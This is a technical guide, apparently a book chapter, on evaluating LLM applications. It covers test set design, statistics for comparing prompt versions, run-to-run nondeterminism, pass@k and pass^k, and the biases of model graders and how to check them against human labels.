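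A test set also needs cases where the behaviour should not occur. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its Claude app, it included questions that called for a search, such as the weather, and questions the model could answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Anthropic revised both the prompts and the tests many times to get the balance right. If all the shop's cases involved damaged goods delivered last week, an assistant that refunded everyone in full would score 100%. Each refund case could be paired with a similar case where the assistant should refuse a refund, such as the same kettle delivered 45 days ago.

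The set should also cover every job the prompt affects. The full results of Commey's prompt study, first published in January 2026, show why. Commey tested a minimal baseline, a short added instruction to follow the task, generic rules appended to the user's message, a fuller system prompt, and guidance worded to avoid conflict with the task. The table shows how many of 30 cases passed every check.

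| Model and task | Baseline | Short addition | Generic rules | Fuller prompt | Non-conflicting guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3, cited answers | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, cited answers | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

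The fuller prompt greatly improved extraction, but both models passed fewer cited-answer cases with it. With the generic rules, Qwen passed 17 fewer cited-answer cases and Llama passed three more, so a result for one model may not carry over to its replacement. Commey ran each case once per prompt, and differences of three or four cases could easily be chance.

The zero in the first row is suspect. In an earlier comparison on 20 hand-written extraction cases, Llama passed all 20 with the baseline prompt and 18 with the improved one. The larger set begins with those 20 cases. The most likely explanation is that the later check rejected valid JSON if the model put any other text around it. So whether the fuller prompt is better depends on whether the software that receives the output can handle the extra text.

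### Hard goals, regressions and saturation

The ticket about the cracked kettle belongs in the shop's regression set, while one about three orders, a gift card and a missing parcel might belong in its capability set.

A capability set is saturated when the application passes every case that can be solved. The set can still catch regressions, but it can no longer measure improvement. Even before that point, a large improvement can look small. If an assistant passes 46 of 50 cases, a new model that halves the failures raises the score by only four percentage points.

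Qodo, a startup that makes code-review software, had this problem with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released in late 2025. According to Anthropic, Qodo was unimpressed at first because its tests asked for code in a single attempt, while the model's gains were on longer and more complex tasks. Qodo then built tests in which the model worked as an agent, which showed the improvement much more clearly. More single-attempt cases would probably not have helped, because the set lacked these longer, more complex tasks.

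### GitHub's tests for secret scanning

GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production*, from August 2026, describes a test set for a narrower job. GitHub scans code for passwords, tokens and other credentials that developers have published by mistake, and it wanted a model to filter out the many false alarms. Hiding a real leak can do more harm than raising a false alarm, so the team limited how far recall, the share of real credentials still flagged, could fall. It then looked for the version that removed the most false alarms within that limit.

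The team kept the messy code around each suspicious string in the test inputs. This exposed cases where the model gave a plausible explanation of the wrong string, which is easy to miss if each example contains only one string. The team also could not treat a closed alert as proof of a false alarm, because developers also close alerts after replacing a leaked credential, or to get on with their work. It therefore recommends manual review of important or ambiguous cases. Similarly, the shop should not assume that a closed ticket means a satisfied customer.

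GitHub filled gaps with synthetic cases modelled on failures it had seen, such as placeholders that resemble passwords. It also sorted errors by their source: the model, the prompt, the input, the surrounding software, the dataset or the label. A wrong label should be corrected in the data, because rewriting the prompt to match it would make the product worse.

The final system produced 95% fewer false alarms on the offline set and kept recall within the limit. GitHub doesn't give the size of the set or the limit. It presents the result as grounds for a live experiment. In an earlier post, *Making secret scanning more trustworthy*, Wakabayashi said that evaluation on live traffic was continuing. The 95% figure is probably too high, because the team reached it through repeated testing and GitHub mentions no separate set of unseen cases.

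### Overfitting and ageing

A team that keeps choosing whichever prompt scores best on the same cases will partly be selecting for luck. If ten equally good prompts each have an 80% chance of passing any given case, and the team runs each once on 50 cases, the highest of the ten scores will average about 88%. Developers can also overfit by adding a line to the prompt for each failed case. For example, a rule that kettles count as fragile goods may fix a failed case about a kettle without helping when a customer orders a teapot.

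Commey recommends held-out cases, which the team never uses to choose between versions or to guide changes. The shop might develop on 70 cases and run the other 30 only before a release. If a developer edits the prompt to fix a held-out failure, the team should move that case to the development set and replace it with a new one. Near-duplicates, such as ten tickets about one faulty batch of kettles, should go on the same side of the split. The team also needs to keep held-out cases out of any training data. It can also check for overfitting by rewording the development cases, since an overfitted prompt may fail when the customer says the same thing differently.

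Test sets also go out of date. If the shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, some of the expected answers immediately become wrong. New products and new kinds of customer change the mix of tickets more slowly. Every month or so, the team can add a random sample of recent traffic, repeat the error analysis, and check old answers against current policy. Recording where each case came from helps the team see whether synthetic inputs or old complaints are taking up a growing share of the set. After a refresh, the team should also run the previous version of the assistant on the new set, because otherwise a lower score could mean only that the new cases are harder.

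## When is a difference in test scores more than chance?

The shop wants to know how its assistant will handle all future tickets, but a test set is only a sample, and another equally good sample would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures how much the score typically varies between such samples. For n independent cases that each pass or fail, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share that pass. If the assistant passes 160 of 200 cases, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or about 2.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, here from about 74% to 86%. Over many samples, about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true success rate.

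The formula assumes that the team drew its cases at random from the tickets it cares about, not from complaints. The standard error also leaves out systematic mistakes by the grader, which don't shrink as the team adds cases.

### One comparison on 200 cases

Suppose the shop edits its prompt, then runs the old version (A) and the new one (B) once each on the same 200 cases. These results are invented.

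| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 154 | 6 |
| A fails | 14 | 26 |

A passes 160 cases (80%) and B passes 168 (84%). With only these totals, we would have to treat the results as independent samples. The standard error of the gap would then be √(2.8² + 2.6²), or about 3.8 points, so a 4-point gap could easily be chance.

The table, unlike the totals, shows that the versions had the same result in 180 cases. The whole gap comes from the other 20, of which B fixed 14 and broke 6. If the team scores each case +1 for a fix, −1 for a break and 0 for no change, the average is still 4 points, but its standard error is only about 2.2 points.

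Pairing helps because the two versions mostly struggle with the same cases. A sample with harder tickets would lower both scores and leave the gap much the same. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives the variance (the squared standard error) of a paired difference as the sum of the two scores' variances minus twice their covariance. The more the two sets of results rise and fall together, the larger the covariance and the smaller the variance of the difference. Miller, who works at Anthropic, calls this reduction in noise "free" because the team has already run both versions on the same cases.

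An exact test uses only the 20 cases whose result changed. If the versions were equally good, each of these would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like a coin toss. Twenty tosses give at least 14 heads or at least 14 tails about 12% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.12, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.3 to 8.3 points. The results fit anything from no improvement to a large one, so the team shouldn't report that the new prompt helped or that it made no difference.

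The same totals can lead to a different conclusion. If B had fixed eight cases and broken none, the p-value would be 0.008. With 30 fixed and 22 broken, it would be about 0.33. A team that saves only the overall scores can't tell these situations apart.

### Why outputs differ at temperature zero

Some of those 20 cases might have changed even between two runs of version A. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same input should always produce the same output.

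Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the same prompt can produce different outputs even when the model always picks the most probable token. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. A server processes several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. The probabilities computed for one request therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference can change which one the model picks.

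One changed word can lead an agent to take a different action. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open models in two agent programs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that involve fixing reported problems in open-source software. It ran each of 12 configurations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. A configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the gap. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

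Results on shorter tasks seem to vary less between runs. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated single questions at temperature zero and found that correctness differed between runs in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. In *MemCode* (2026), the scores from six runs of a system that answers questions about long conversations differed by at most 0.84 points, or 13 of 1,540 questions.

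Teams can't always set the temperature. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), OpenAI's interface rejects the setting for its reasoning models, while DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts but ignores it. A team that runs its own model can make the outputs repeatable, but LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this causes an average slowdown of about 34%.

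Repeatable outputs don't make a test more informative, and Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. If a model gets a case right 60% of the time, that case will score either 0% or 100% at a setting that always produces the same answer. Lowering the temperature can also change what the team is measuring. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' configurations, the success rate was 31.4% at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. The shop should test its assistant at the setting its customers will get.

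### Repeated trials

Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts. One comes from the choice of cases, because some are harder than others, and only more cases will reduce it. The other comes from variation between trials, which the team can reduce by running each case several times and averaging. If the success rates of individual cases are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, running each case twice instead of once cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. Further trials can't bring the total reduction above two thirds.

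The team should first average the trials within each case, then calculate the standard error across cases. Trials of the same case share its difficulty, so five trials on each of 200 cases are not 1,000 independent observations.

Repeated trials help most in paired comparisons, where much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that noise between trials usually made up most of what remained. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models had to differ by about 11 points to reach significance when Wang treated their scores as independent. Pairing lowered this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated trials lowered it to between 2 and 4. On another benchmark, though, the choice of cases contributed more noise than the trials did at a low temperature. All of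 Wang's data come from tasks with correct answers, so the findings may not apply to graders of tone.

Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. Under one plausible set of assumptions, a team would need about 969 independent cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, even with no noise between trials. With 198 cases and noisy trials, running ten trials per case instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. If the shop's versions really differ by 4 points and about a tenth of cases continue to change, the formula gives about 480 cases with one trial each.

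Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical level of noise they saw, detecting a 2-point improvement would take nine runs per agent and detecting a 1-point improvement would take 36. Those figures cover only variation between trials on the same 500 tasks, so they don't show whether the improvement would carry over to other tasks. For a regression test, though, the specific cases may be what matters. If the cracked-kettle case used to pass ten trials out of ten and now passes four, the drop is very unlikely to be chance, even without results from other cases.

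### Cases that share a source

A team can also overstate its precision by counting near-copies as separate cases. If the shop makes ten variants of each of 20 tickets, it has 200 cases but only 20 independent situations. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for how much results within a group vary together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. To compare two versions, the team applies the same correction to the case-by-case differences.

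When cases come in groups of m, the textbook rule is to multiply the standard error for independent cases by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With ten variants per ticket and a correlation of 0.5, the shop's 200 cases would give about as much information as 36 independent ones.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this kind of prediction on real results. Across repeated draws of 100 maths problems, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. With only ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score about half the time. Clustered methods also work poorly when there are very few groups, because there is little to compare. Qiu instead estimated the correlation from earlier results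 and used it to widen the intervals, which then contained the true single-trial success rate between 93% and 98% of the time.

### Small test sets

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many specialised test sets are too small for this approximation. If an assistant passes 20 cases out of 20, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the team could be certain that the assistant never fails. In the paper's simulations with 100 cases, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger for smaller sets.

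For a single pass rate, they recommend either the Wilson interval, an older formula that behaves well near 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian interval. The Bayesian method first treats all success rates as equally likely, then updates on the results. For 20 passes out of 20, both give a lower limit of about 84%. For paired comparisons, they propose a Bayesian model of both versions' success rates and the correlation between them. This model did well in their main simulations partly because they generated the data from the model's own assumptions. On data that broke those assumptions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the normal ones.

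A more recent paper, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), favours a simpler method for pairs. It used simulations to choose methods for sets of 15 to 100 cases. For paired passes and failures, the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' method and ran much faster. The Bonett–Price interval works like the ordinary paired interval, but first adds one imaginary fix and one imaginary break. For sets of fewer than 100 cases, Arawjo also advises against bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the test results.

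The choice of method hardly matters for the shop's 200 cases, because the result is inconclusive either way. The Bonett–Price interval runs from about −0.6 to 8.5 points, compared with −0.3 to 8.3 from the normal formula. Arawjo's preferred test, a less cautious version of the exact one, gives a p-value of about 0.08 instead of 0.12.

### pass@k and pass^k

With several trials per case, a team can report *pass@k* and *pass^k* as well as the average. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

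Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Its chance of three successes in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. This is right if every task has a 75% success rate, but not if the rates vary. Suppose a test set has two tasks, with success rates of 50% and 100%. The average is still 75%, but the chances of three successes are 12.5% and 100%, which average about 56%. The team therefore has to calculate pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for each task and then average the results, rather than raise the overall score to the power k.

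An agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. If every task had that success rate, the agent would solve about 0.5% of them in five out of five attempts and 88% at least once. It actually solved 15.5% in all five attempts and 52.9% at least once.

If a case passes c of m trials, the standard estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k trials in which every trial passed, or C(c, k)/C(m, k). For nine passes in ten trials and k = 3, this gives 84/120, or 70%. Cubing the observed 90% pass rate instead gives 73%. With only a few trials, estimates made that way are slightly too high on average.

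pass@k suits jobs where someone can pick out the successful attempt, such as writing code that has to pass existing tests. It would flatter a refund assistant, because the customer gets whatever the first attempt produces. pass^k shows how many kinds of ticket the assistant handles dependably, though the number of customers it fails on a given day still depends on the ordinary success rate.

Repeating one wording of a request can make an assistant look more reliable than it is. Faghih and colleagues compared five answers to the same wording with answers to five equivalent wordings. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the chance that all five answers were right was significantly lower when the wording varied, and the largest drop was 11.3 points. The shop could include several wordings of each request, provided it treats them as one group when it calculates the standard error.

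### What 20 to 50 cases can detect

With the 20 to 50 starting cases that Anthropic suggests, a new version that breaks nothing must fix at least six cases to bring the p-value of the exact paired test below 0.05. That is a gain of 30 points on 20 cases or 12 points on 50. If the new version also breaks two cases, it must fix ten, a net gain of 16 points on 50 cases. A team would often miss true effects of these sizes. A change that fixes 12% of cases across all tickets and breaks none would reach six fixes on a set of 50 only a little over half the time.

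A starter set can confirm that a new prompt has fixed a common failure, such as demanding unnecessary photographs, but it can't distinguish an 80% success rate from 84%. A clean result is also weak evidence that a rare failure is absent. If the assistant skips the identity check on 2% of refunds, a random sample of 50 refund cases will contain no skipped checks 36% of the time.

### Choosing the best of many prompts

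These calculations assume the team planned a single comparison. When a team tries ten equally good prompts, the one with the highest score will look better than it is, as the earlier example with 50 cases showed. Formal tests also produce false findings when a team makes many comparisons. Arawjo describes a developer choosing among eight models and five prompts. The 40 combinations allow 780 pairwise comparisons, and if all the combinations were equally good, a significance threshold of 0.05 would produce about 39 false findings on average.

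The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. It is too strict when the comparisons share test cases and their results are correlated, so Arawjo recommends methods that account for this correlation. Corrections can change conclusions. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such tests, re-analysed a public comparison of models and found that about a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction.

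A correction makes the team less likely to declare a false winner, but the winner's score is still inflated. To estimate the real improvement, the team should run the chosen prompt and the old one on its held-out cases.

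## How does a model grade another model's output, and where does it err?

Model graders, often called LLM judges, make several kinds of systematic mistakes, which more test cases can't correct. Some have become much rarer since researchers first measured them in 2023, while others have hardly changed.

### What the grader sees and returns

A model grader's prompt contains the user's input, the output to grade and a rubric (the written standard for a pass). The prompt may also include a reference answer, the documents the application retrieved, or the whole trace. The grader returns a verdict, usually with a short explanation. Code then reads the verdict and combines it with the results of other checks.

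If the grader sees only the ticket about the cracked kettle and the reply, it can tell whether the reply is polite but not whether $38 is the right refund. The shop could use this prompt to check a reply against the refund policy:

```text
Check one reply from an online shop's support assistant.
Judge only whether it follows the refund policy.
Ignore its tone and length.

Refund policy: {policy}
Order record: {order}
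Results of tool calls: {tool_results}
Customer's ticket: {ticket}
Reply to check: {reply}

PASS: every statement in the reply about eligibility, amount,
  timing or required evidence agrees with the material above.
FAIL: at least one such statement contradicts that material, or
  the reply adds a requirement that is not in the policy.
UNKNOWN: the material above is not enough to decide.

First quote the policy clause that decides the case and explain
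your reasoning in one or two sentences. Then write PASS, FAIL or
UNKNOWN on the last line.
```

Anthropic recommends giving the grader an "Unknown" option so that it doesn't make up information it lacks. The team then has to decide how to count the unknowns. Suppose 170 of 200 replies pass, 20 fail and 10 are unknown. The pass rate is 85% if the total includes the unknowns and 89% if it leaves them out. A person should read the 10 unknown replies, which are probably harder than average.

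Microsoft's *Building AX evals that actually work* (2026), a guide to testing whether coding agents use a technology correctly, adds a "skipped" verdict for checks that don't apply. The refund prompt would need this verdict if it also received tickets about lost parcels, since a reply that never mentions refunds would otherwise pass. Microsoft found that its grader gave plausible but wrong overall scores when asked to calculate them. The grader now returns only a verdict and evidence for each check, and code calculates the score.

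### Scales, pairs and separate criteria

A numerical score keeps detail that a pass/fail verdict discards, but it is useful only if all graders mean the same thing by a 3. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation* (Huang, Chew and colleagues, 2025) had 20 model configurations estimate, from 0 to 100, how fully 100 software test scripts covered their requirements. GPT-4.1 Nano came within five points of the experts' score 66.8% of the time, but matched it exactly only 0.4% of the time. That accuracy may be good enough to track an average, but it is less suitable if every script must score at least 80, because an error of a few points can turn a pass into a fail.

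A team can compare two versions of an application by showing the grader a reply from each and asking which is better. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) note in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that such comparisons can reveal differences that separate scores miss, and that scores are more likely than comparisons to shift when the grader's model changes. But the number of pairs grows quickly (ten versions make 45), and the better of two replies may still be unacceptable. The shop could grade policy compliance one reply at a time and use pairs to choose between two styles of apology.

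Anthropic also recommends a separate grader for each criterion. With one broad rubric, a grader might give a good score to a reply with the wrong refund amount because its apology is warm. Separate grades also help developers see what to fix, although grading four criteria takes four model calls.

Grading each criterion separately doesn't always make verdicts more consistent. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues asked four models to compare news summaries. In seven of eight settings, the order of the summaries affected the models' choices more often when they picked a winner on each of four criteria than when they picked one overall. One likely reason is that two well-written summaries can be equally fluent, so neither is the right choice on that criterion.

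### From MT-Bench to current models

Model grading became widespread after Zheng and colleagues' 2023 study, which introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. They had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six models. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human verdicts 85% of the time, and people agreed with one another 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%. These results are dated, and some of the answers came from very weak models. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two models were closely matched and nearly 100% when one was much better. A team comparing two versions of a prompt is usually comparing closely matched systems.

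Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders, including leading models from early 2026, with reasoning switched off. On MT-Bench, the graders still agreed with people only 79% to 85% of the time, probably because people disagree with each other about the same answers. The improvement is much clearer on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. In the *JudgeBench* paper (2024), a grader built on GPT-4o chose the correct answer about 57% of the time. Using a different prompt, Norman and colleagues measured 67% for GPT-4o and about 96% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

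*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested newer models in October 2026. The table shows its results on 439 user questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The last row is for a decision model, which returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text.

| Grader | Chose the preferred answer | Same verdict when repeated | Cost per 1,000 verdicts |
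|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 95.9% | $0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 95.4% | $7.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 76% | 98.2% | $2.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80% | 96.4% | $7.28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80% | 97.0% | $1.48 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 91.1% | $1.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72% | 90.7% | $0.31 |
| Jev 1.13 | 78% | 98.2% | $0.04 |

Some of the rejected answers may be as good as the preferred ones, so the first column probably understates the best graders' accuracy. The prices are lower than Commey's estimate of $10 to $50, but a grader that reads long traces will cost more.

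Two of the current models gave a different verdict on about 9% of repeats. Ambiguous criteria are one cause of these differences. If a criterion produces different verdicts on the same code, Microsoft advises rewriting it before trying a stronger model. For example, "Uses proper error handling" doesn't define "proper", so a better criterion would specify which errors the code must catch and what it must do after catching them. Microsoft doesn't report how much this helps. Consistent verdicts can also be wrong. Qwen 3 8B was among the most repeatable graders in Norman and colleagues' study, but it was also the most influenced by the order of the answers.

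### Order of presentation

In 2023, model graders often made the mistake of changing their verdict when two answers were swapped. Zheng and colleagues gave graders pairs of very similar answers, and GPT-4 reached the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, compared with 23.8% for Claude-v1. Lukassen and colleagues measured how many more verdicts changed after a swap than after repeating the comparison in the same order. The difference was 37 and 21 percentage points for the two older models in the table, but at most 6 for the five language models from 2026.

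Position bias persists in smaller models and when the answers are close in quality. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), which studied order effects in general, found that they were worse in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and almost disappeared when models reasoned at length first. Zarei and colleagues tested older or smaller graders on summaries of similar length and quality. In 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the grader and the prompt layout, the grader chose the same position after the summaries were swapped, usually the one next to the source article. Zarei and colleagues suggest that position decides the verdict when the grader can't find a difference in quality. This is plausible, but the affected pairs were hardly more alike than the others.

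The direction of position bias can also change with the task. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. On the news summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it picked whichever summary came second in both orders for 273 pairs, and whichever came first for 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a small order effect on MT-Bench, but in *BayesJudge* it chose the second position both times for 794 pairs and the first for one. A team therefore has to measure the effect on its own data.

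The usual remedy is to grade each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times, which doubles the cost. Telling the grader to ignore the order may not work. Lukassen and colleagues did this in their prompt, and all eight decision models they tested were still biased.

Zarei and colleagues let the grader answer "equal" and had it analyse the summaries on each criterion before comparing them. Together, these changes cut the number of verdicts that depended on the order of the summaries by 44% to 65%. But the graders then called most pairs equal in both orders, and chose a consistent winner in only 9% to 29%. It is unknown whether people would also have called those pairs equal. Showing the grader one reply at a time avoids the order effect.

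### Length and emotional tone

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether model graders favor repetition by taking 23 answers that contained lists and adding a reworded copy of each list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

The newest models seem to err in the other direction. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer, all five models from 2026 switched to the worse one often enough to count as biased. Some of these switches may have been reasonable, because padding makes an answer worse.

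Results for slightly older models conflict. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 graders, though they used only one prompt. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. That share fell to 57% after they used code to count words and asked for revisions to keep every summary to about a tenth of its article's length. Some of the longer summaries may have deserved to win, since they can include more facts. But in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with human verdicts, most of the 12 graders preferred longer responses more than people did on most criteria. The shop could set a length limit for replies and enforce it with an assertion, which would give the grader fewer chances to err.

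Emotional tone can still mislead model graders. Lukassen and colleagues compared answers with versions rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and found the 2026 models no less sensitive to tone than the older ones. When the better answer had the emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop. Still, a support assistant apologises often, so the shop should check that an apology doesn't change the grader's verdict on policy.

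### Preference for the grader's own outputs

A grader may favour answers written by the same model. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's own answers won about 10% more often when GPT-4 was the grader than when people were. For Claude-v1 the difference was about 25%. They had too little data to say whether this was a bias. Such a bias is hard to measure because a strong model may prefer its own answers for being better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises earlier studies for not separating bias from differences in quality.

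*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) partly addresses this objection. Eight models answered medical questions, and each then ranked all eight answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. Even the models with some of the weakest answers favoured their own. One possible reason is that a model that gets a fact wrong in its answer will accept the same error when grading. *PRIMEAPE* also found that most graders favoured related models more than people or unrelated graders did. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of this kind.

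The obvious remedy is a grader from another company, though none of these studies measures how much that helps. If the shop is comparing two prompts for the same model, any self-preference should mostly cancel out. Self-preference matters more when the shop is choosing between two suppliers' models and one of those models is also the grader.

### What the grader doesn't know

Microsoft describes a related problem in testing code. If a coding model doesn't know a technology well, it may use it incorrectly, and the grader probably doesn't know the technology well either. If the criterion is vague, such as "uses the SDK correctly" (an SDK is a kit of code for building on a company's product), the grader relies on its own idea of correct use and passes broken code. A model asked to write the criteria may make the same mistakes.

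Microsoft's remedy is a checklist in which someone who knows the technology states what passes and what fails. Automated checks should also build and run the project, since a program can look right and still not work. In Microsoft's experience, a small model with detailed criteria can match a leading model with vague ones, but the company gives no figures.

Some checks don't suit a model grader. Microsoft's small grader could not reliably determine whether a project used the latest version of a library, and rewording the criterion didn't help. The grader now only identifies the installed version, and a tool compares it with the latest one.

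The shop's policy is easier to supply than a whole technology. Without it, a grader might treat free return postage as normal and pass a reply that promises it. But including the policy may not be enough. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of published research, warns that graders sometimes rely on what they learned in training instead of the references in the prompt.

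That survey covers 33 papers, mainly about languages other than English, where graders tend to be weaker because models know many of those languages less well. In one, Fu and Liu measured how consistent graders were across 25 languages. The average was about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved it. In another, GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did when people disagreed, especially in languages with little training data or a non-Latin script. These papers date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better. But eight of the 33 didn't check their graders against people or known answers, and some others checked only in English. If the shop answers tickets in Thai, it needs to check its grader against human verdicts on Thai replies.

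### Reasoning and panels

Reasoning before giving a verdict can help a grader avoid being misled by the answer it is grading. In Zheng and colleagues' small test on maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. That fell to 6 when it solved the problem first, and to 3 when it solved the problem in a separate call and then used its solution as a reference.

More reasoning is not always worth the price. In Huang and colleagues' study, raising GPT-5's reasoning from low to high reduced its average error from 7.7 to 6.2 points but raised the cost per 1,000 scripts from $24 to $79. The much smaller GPT-5 Nano and two open models became less accurate with more reasoning. GPT-4o Mini, an older model without this setting, had an average error of 6.1 points and cost about $1 per 1,000 scripts. But it was one of the weaker graders on JudgeBench, so a cheap grader that works well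 for one job may be poor at another.

A panel combines the verdicts of several graders. If three graders are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right about 97% of the time. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed panels of smaller, varied models as an alternative to one large grader. Later work shows that models often make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another, and estimated that the panel was worth about two independent votes. On one dataset the panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

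*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise found no panel that reliably beat its best member. On 83 questions that the decision model Jev had confidently got wrong, a panel of three language models gave the same wrong answer 82 times. Some of the human labels for these questions may be wrong, but unanimous agreement among graders is still weaker evidence than it seems. A panel may still protect a team that doesn't know which grader is best, but it needs several calls for every verdict.

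Choosing a different panel of graders for each text can work better than using a single grader or a fixed panel. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a system to predict which of ten graders would agree with human experts on a given text. The panels it chose matched the experts' rankings more closely, and worked best with about five to eight members. But training the system requires many human scores, and a team that has those can also use them to find its best single grader.

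## How is a model grader checked against human judgement?

A team can check a model grader by having people label a sample of the outputs it has graded. The team then compares the two sets of labels to measure how often the grader passes bad outputs and how often it fails good ones. It can use these error rates to correct the grader's pass rate.

### Collecting the labels

In a routine Husain describes, a colleague received a spreadsheet every few days with 25 to 50 outputs, each accompanied by the grader's verdict and reasons. The colleague added their own verdict, a critique and a better output, and Husain used these to revise the grader's prompt. Husain prefers good-or-bad labels because finer scores are harder to manage.

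This routine is good for improving a grader but less good for measuring one. The labeller could see the grader's verdict before labelling, which may have influenced the label, and Husain then revised the prompt to fit those labels. As with test cases, a team needs a held-out set for the final check, and people should label it without seeing the grader's verdicts.

### Four kinds of result

Suppose the shop's team holds back 300 labelled replies to check its policy grader. These results are invented.

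| | Grader passes | Grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| People say good | 180 | 20 |
| People say bad | 5 | 95 |

Sensitivity is the share of good replies that the grader passes, here 180 of 200, or 90%. Specificity is the share of bad replies that it fails, here 95 of 100, or 95%. The grader and the people agree on 275 of the 300 replies, or 92%.

The team deliberately included many bad replies. If 95% of ordinary replies are good, a grader that passes everything will agree with people 95% of the time and catch no failures. The shop's grader would agree with people only 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95), so it would score lower on raw agreement than the grader that passes everything. Husain gives a similar warning and used raw agreement only because about half the outputs in that project were failures.

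Chance-corrected agreement partly fixes this. The best-known version, Cohen's kappa, is (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). Expected agreement is how often the grader and the human would agree if the grader gave the same number of passes at random. For the grader that passes everything, observed and expected agreement are both 95%, so kappa is zero. But kappa also depends on how common failures are. The shop's grader has a kappa of 0.82 on the labelled set and would have 0.45 on ordinary replies, even though its error rates are the same.

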